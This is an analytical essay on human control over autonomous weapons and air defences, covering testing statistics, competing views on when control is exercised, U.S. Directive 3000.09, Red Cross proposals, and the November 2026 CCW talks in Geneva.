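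A realistic test of a weapon would use crews of normal experience on shifts of normal length, keep hostile tracks rare, and hide known faults among them. Even then it could not easily prove that mistaken attacks are rare. If the true rate is *p* per friendly flight, the chance of getting through *n* flights without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need this to be 5% or less, which works out at:

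*n ≈ 3 ÷ p*

Patriot's rate in Iraq was about one mistaken shootdown in 20,000 sorties. To show that a new system is better, a crew would have to handle about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shootdown, which would take 600 days at 100 flights a day. After a major software update, the count might have to start again.

Testers can learn more from fewer trials by concentrating on cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a friendly jet descending towards its base with a broken IFF transponder. Such trials can expose a specific weakness before it shows up in a war and show what the training school should teach, but they can't establish how often the weapon will be wrong in combat.

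### Control at the moment of firing, or before?

Bode and Watts consider the interaction between operator and machine decisive because it takes place when a weapon is used, not at earlier stages such as research and development. Their three conditions are system understanding, situational awareness and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's output. They call these "hard boundaries" that no new weapon should cross, and add that respecting them could relieve operators, whom militaries now unintentionally set up to fail.

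The opposing view, which Schmitt, Wood and DiNapoli all broadly support, is that people can exercise control earlier, when they write the targeting criteria, place the weapon and choose its mode. If some missile engagements are too short for a person to take part in, as Hawley accepts, requiring a late human decision could get people killed.

#### A close-in gun

Suppose a ship's gun can hit an incoming missile from two kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second. The missile covers that distance in less than seven seconds. If the gun waits three seconds for an operator's approval, the missile comes 900 metres closer and the gun loses almost half of its firing time.

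Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what else is in the sky. If waiting lets one extra missile in ten hit the ship, and each hit kills 37 people, as many as died on the USS Stark, then waiting causes an average of 3.7 more deaths per incoming missile. Another assumption is that the operator would stop half of all mistaken shots.

- If a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a friendly jet, the operator saves an average of one life for each such shot. Waiting saves lives overall only if the gun would make more than 3.7 mistaken shots for every real missile.
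- If a mistaken shot would kill 150 people in an airliner, the operator saves an average of 75. Waiting is then worthwhile if the gun would make more than about one mistaken shot for every 20 real missiles.

These numbers are invented, and counting all deaths equally is disputable, but they show why the same rule can be wrong for a warship in mid-ocean and right for a battery near an airport.

Taken strictly, Bode and Watts's conditions rule out the gun's automatic mode, because nobody can scrutinise a target in six seconds. The rival view permits it if the captain switches it on only when an attack is likely, blocks out the directions from which friendly aircraft approach, and restricts it to objects that fly as low and as fast as a missile. The rival view is more convincing for a ship far from air routes. The captain can know nearly everything relevant before the missile appears, so an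 operator's last-second approval would delay firing and add little.

#### A drone over a town

Bode and Watts's view implies that the operator of a drone searching a town for military lorries must see the target clearly, know what the recognition software tends to confuse, and be able to call off the attack. If jamming cuts the video before the operator has checked the target, the drone should not strike.

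A commander who relies on earlier control would choose the streets, the hour and the types of vehicle. But a lorry that carried soldiers in the morning may carry bread in the afternoon, and a family may walk past it a minute after launch. The commander cannot know these things in advance. A commander who took earlier control seriously would therefore either keep the drone out of the town or insist on a live check, which is roughly what Bode and Watts want.

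The argument from speed is also weaker here, because breaking off a drone attack usually means losing only the chance to hit that lorry, whereas a ship may be lost if its gun holds fire. Breaking off could do more harm if troops are under fire from the lorry, but they could also tell the operator what they see.

The most important moment of control therefore depends on when someone can learn whether a target is lawful or protected. Bode and Watts are too categorical about the gun, but their critics can't use the gun to justify a drone that chooses its own targets among civilians.

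### What existing and proposed rules demand

A rule can require that a person takes part in an attack without requiring that this person knows anything or has time to think.

The clearest example is an American law from 1987. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch, worried Congress, so Congress barred federal agencies from developing command systems for such a defence that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law covered only the boost phase, when a missile's rocket is still burning, and the phase just after it. It did not apply to Patriot, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. An officer who pressed a button within seconds, relying on a computer's warning, would apparently have satisfied the wording.

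The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

The directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and the Pentagon must test the weapon realistically. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the period and area its users intended, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

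The directive also exempts many air defence weapons from senior review. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against missiles or other objects in attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. Operators have the least time in such attacks. The requirements for training and testing still apply.

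The Red Cross sets a higher standard. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban outright any weapon whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force, and any autonomous weapon that deliberately targets people. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limiting the target types, duration, area and scale of all other autonomous weapons, allowing their use only where no civilians are present, and requiring supervision that lets a person intervene in time.

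Under the Red Cross proposal, having someone watch an unpredictable weapon without understanding it would not make the weapon lawful. But it is hard to decide how much a user must be able to predict. The operator of a Harpy knows that it will attack a certain kind of radar but not which one, and the captain of a ship with an automatic gun doesn't know which missile it will shoot at. The Red Cross presumably doesn't mean that users must foresee each target, so a treaty would have to say what they are allowed not to know. The gun could probably be allowed on a ship far out at sea, but a drone hunting vehicles in a town would be banned because civilians are present.

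The draft text in the UN talks proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The phrase resembles the American "appropriate levels" and does not by itself guarantee the operator knowledge or time. The experts' group that produced the draft had agreed in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration, area and scale, and train operators properly, so the idea of informed use does appear in the talks. The ICRC called the elements in a later draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, though it proposed additions.

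| Rule or proposal | What a person must do | Knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American law of 1987 | Decide before the defence opens fire | None specified | None specified |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | No minimum |
| Red Cross | Supervise the weapon and intervene if necessary | Enough to predict the weapon's effects | Enough to intervene |
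| UN draft phrase | Exercise judgement and control suited to the context | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |
| Bode and Watts | Scrutinise the target and be able to abort | Of both the system and the situation | Enough to scrutinise |

A treaty on autonomous weapons may also fail to cover the cases that most resemble the shootdowns. The UN and the Red Cross both define these weapons as ones that select and attack targets *without human intervention*. A person had to fire the Vincennes's missiles, so a treaty with that scope would not have covered them, and it would not cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode. A state could exempt a weapon by adding an approval button, even if the person pressing it had ten seconds and saw only a missile symbol. To prevent this, the drafters would have to define intervention by what the person knows and can do.

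### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. In 2016 they decided to set up a formal group of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript (2026). The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report.

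*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes part of a Swiss foreign ministry announcement that refers to "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument" on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The participants in the talks did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that the experts' group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

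This is less than supporters had sought. In early October seven countries had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Later that month Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a draft protocol by 2028. The word "protocol" would have pointed to a binding text, since the convention's existing protocols bind the states that accept them, while an "instrument" need not be binding.

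But the mandate goes a little further than the previous one. The group's 2023 task, recalled in the UN's *Final report* (2025), was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The group now has to draft the instrument itself.

*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

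Some observers and former officers told Farge that states should be ready to consider a separate process. This could let supporters agree on a stricter text, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. If a standard requiring operators to have knowledge and time were adopted this way, it would bind mainly the states that already favour it.

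### Does practice lower the standard before a treaty sets one?

Bode and Watts think that militaries have been setting a norm simply by using automated air defences. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. It need not be law or be written down.

They argue that states give machines more of the work, one upgrade at a time. When an airliner or a friendly jet is shot down, states change procedures or training but do not ask whether the division of work between human and machine is acceptable. Giving a supervisor only seconds to object comes to seem like a normal amount of human control. Delegates in Geneva debate what "meaningful" control should require while their own armed forces already treat something weaker as sufficient. If a treaty later bases its standard on existing practice, it will make that weaker control the official standard.

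The American directive fits this account, since officials seem to have written its exemption for supervised defence of ships and bases to fit weapons they already had. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants strict rules, also suggested in 2020 that systems such as the Phalanx seemed acceptable.

Both facts could also mean that people considered these weapons and judged them acceptable because they mostly shoot at missiles, close to the ship or base they protect. The exemption was also made openly, in a published directive. And practice does not always move towards less control. The Army increased human control over Patriot after 2003, and by about 2020 it required a person to order every engagement of an aircraft.

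The catalogue of 28 air defence systems can't decide between these explanations, because it mostly records what the machines are able to do. Evidence that practice comes first would have to show people's standards changing after they adopt a weapon. Researchers could look for that in several ways:

- They could trace what each state has said in Geneva since 2014 and see whether its demands for human control soften after it buys a more automated weapon. Comparing a state with its own past is better than comparing it with others, since powerful militaries may both buy such weapons and resist treaties for unrelated reasons.
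- They could compare successive editions of the same military's manuals. Bode and Watts's account predicts that exemptions first written for missiles will spread to aircraft, vehicles and eventually people.
- They could ask officers how much time and information an operator needs before approving an attack by a new drone, after telling a randomly chosen half of them that navies have used automatic guns for more than 40 years. If precedent lowers the standard, that half should accept less.

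The claim would be weaker if manuals kept getting stricter as automation spread, or if the officers who heard about the guns asked for as much time as the others.
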